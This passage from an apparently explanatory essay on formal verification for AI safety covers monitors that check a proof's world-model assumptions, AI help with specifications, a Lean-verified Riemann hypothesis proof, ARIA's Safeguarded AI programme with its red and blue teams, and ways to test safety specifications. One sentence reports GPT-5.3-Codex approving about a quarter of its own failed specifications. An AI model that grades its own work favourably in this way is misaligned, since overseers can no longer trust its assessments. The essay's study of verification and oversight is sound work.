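A monitor is useful even with a proof, because the proof shows that R′ holds if W does, and the monitor checks for signs that W has become false. Another comment on *In response to critiques* misses this when it calls monitoring an excellent idea, but "entirely pointless" for anyone who believes there is a guarantee. On Schiaparelli, a monitor could have detected that the lander's estimated height was negative while its radar showed it kilometers above the surface. A backup must also be different enough to survive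 the same error, which Ariane 5's standby unit and the Qantas aircraft's other computers were not. A monitor also can't detect what nobody measures, such as a customer joining DNA fragments at home.

Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI to help with specifications by suggesting new ones, criticizing drafts and finding cases where two drafts disagree. The last use is the most convincing, because a person can inspect a concrete case without trusting the AI that found it. An AI's general approval of a specification is much less useful. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications that had failed a test, it approved about a quarter of them. A proof checker lets people accept a proof without trusting its author, but nothing similar exists for specifications.

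### A statement that people can check

Mathematics shows what proof can do without these difficulties. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude, the company's AI. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean and that the community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks.

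Nobody has to read the whole proof to know what it proves. The hypothesis is about a function ζ of complex numbers:

if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The one thing that needs care is the definition of ζ. When the real part of s is greater than 1,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

For every other s except 1, ζ is the extension of this sum that remains differentiable, and a standard theorem says that there is only one. Someone who distrusts the definition in Lean's library can therefore ask for proofs that the function equals the sum where the sum applies and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. A valid proof of this statement cannot turn out to be a proof of something weaker, however long an AI searches.

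The theorem also needs no world model (W), because its truth does not depend on how a sensor, a pilot or an attacker behaves. Only the proof checker still has to be trusted, and independent checks reduce the risk that it is wrong.

Safety has no definition of this kind. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Two careful teams could write different definitions of harm, and neither could prove mathematically that its definition was the right one.

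Some software tasks are closer to the mathematical case. In *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, Alcides Fonseca reports that an AI agent from the company Harmonic fixed bugs in a C library for arithmetic with large numbers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original. The original serves as the specification, so nobody has to write a new one. The faster version keeps any mistakes that remain in the original, but users know from experience how the original behaves.

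### ARIA's move toward software

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting £59 million into a research program called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple originally directed. Nora Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, its revised thesis of May 2026, that the program set out in early 2024 to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that verify what it does.

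The plan has since changed in three ways:

| Change | Reason given |
|---|---|
| In November 2025, ARIA canceled an £18 million machine-learning project and moved the money to tools for modeling and proof | Ordinary AI models would probably soon have the necessary skills |
| ARIA then dropped a second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity | It no longer expected that developers would keep high-risk AI from the public |
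| The 2026 thesis aims to make society more resilient instead of building agreement on gatekeepers | International agreement had become less likely |

The first reason comes from ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, and the second from the program's home page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA does not say that specifications for physical systems had proved too difficult, so the change is not evidence for the critics, but it does move the program toward a field where specifications are easier to write. Ammann, who now directs the program, still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later goals, and the first projects on physical systems are continuing. Before modeling pharmaceutical supply chains, one team interviewed more than 80 people who work in them, which is a sensible way to learn what R should be.

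ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, offers £20 million. It cites a benchmark on which language models wrote verified programs for 82% of specifications in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro called writing the code and proving it correct the two really hard steps. Ammann writes that as those steps get easier, trust depends more on the specifications and the assumptions around them.

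ARIA says in the call that a specification may be incomplete, a threat model may omit real attacks, and assumptions in the trusted base may fail. It therefore planned to pay three to six "blue teams" to build verified software and a separate "red team" to attack it. Each eight-week cycle has six weeks for building and proving, one for the attack, and one for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. The teams must publish their specifications and proofs.

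The call's sample projects show both progress and remaining gaps. The threat model for a verified private-network controller includes an attacker who has taken over a legitimate device, much like the insider missing from the analyses of Needham–Schroeder. But the project would trust whoever issues the devices' identities. The threat model for a verified SSH server describes a stranger who sends arbitrary data to crash the server, confuse it or get in. Taken literally, that would not cover the 2009 attack, which recovered text from another user's connection.

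ARIA also limits its claim to attacks that consist of "sending bits through wires". This excludes fraud against employees, wrong settings, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. By the estimates it cites, the remaining attacks account for only 30–40% of the cost of cybercrime.

As of December 2026, according to its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA will announce the successful teams in the coming months and is still accepting proposals from further blue teams. The best evidence for the approach therefore still comes from an older American program, HACMS, in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by experts, including on a crewed helicopter. This is strong evidence for software isolation, but HACMS did not test a specification of physical harm.

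### Evidence that a physical specification is adequate

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the conditions that make formal verification good evidence. The proof must be sound, the tools must be reliable, the verified model must correspond to the real system, the assumptions must be traceable, and the properties must be shown to cover what is critical. For a physical system, the last three depend on facts about the world, so the evidence for them has to come from observation.

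Engineers could test a world model and a safety specification on past accidents by writing both using only accidents up to a certain year, then replaying the later ones. The world model should allow each sequence of events, and the safety specification should count the result as harm. If both passed on 30 independent later accidents, they might still miss up to about 10% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. A single miss would show which actor or condition had been left out.

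A second test changes the system instead of the history. Testers would add known dangers to the design, such as a worn brake or a sensor that sends brief spikes, and see whether the verifier still accepts it. As with mutation testing of programs, an accepted fault would reveal a weakness only if it causes harm, which testers would have to show in a laboratory or a more detailed simulation. A red team should also be free to try attacks that the world model W does not contain, because attacks chosen only from W test the proof and not W itself.

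Experience in use is the most direct evidence, but it accumulates slowly. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, a fleet has to operate for about three billion hours without one. The 28 million flight hours in the Qantas investigation, even if they had included no dives, would have shown only that dives happen less than about once in nine million hours. Evidence for very low probabilities of harm therefore has to come mostly from the model, which is the part in doubt.

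Monitors can supply evidence faster, because assumptions fail more often than aircraft crash. Suppose a world model predicts that pilots will take longer than five seconds to respond in one of every 1,000 emergencies. If recordings show 20 such delays in 1,000 emergencies, the model is wrong, even if every flight landed safely. If developers published such predictions in advance, and later published every observation that contradicted them, outsiders could judge the world model before it contributed to an accident. This works only for quantities that someone has thought to record, so investigators would also have to examine near misses that the model cannot explain.
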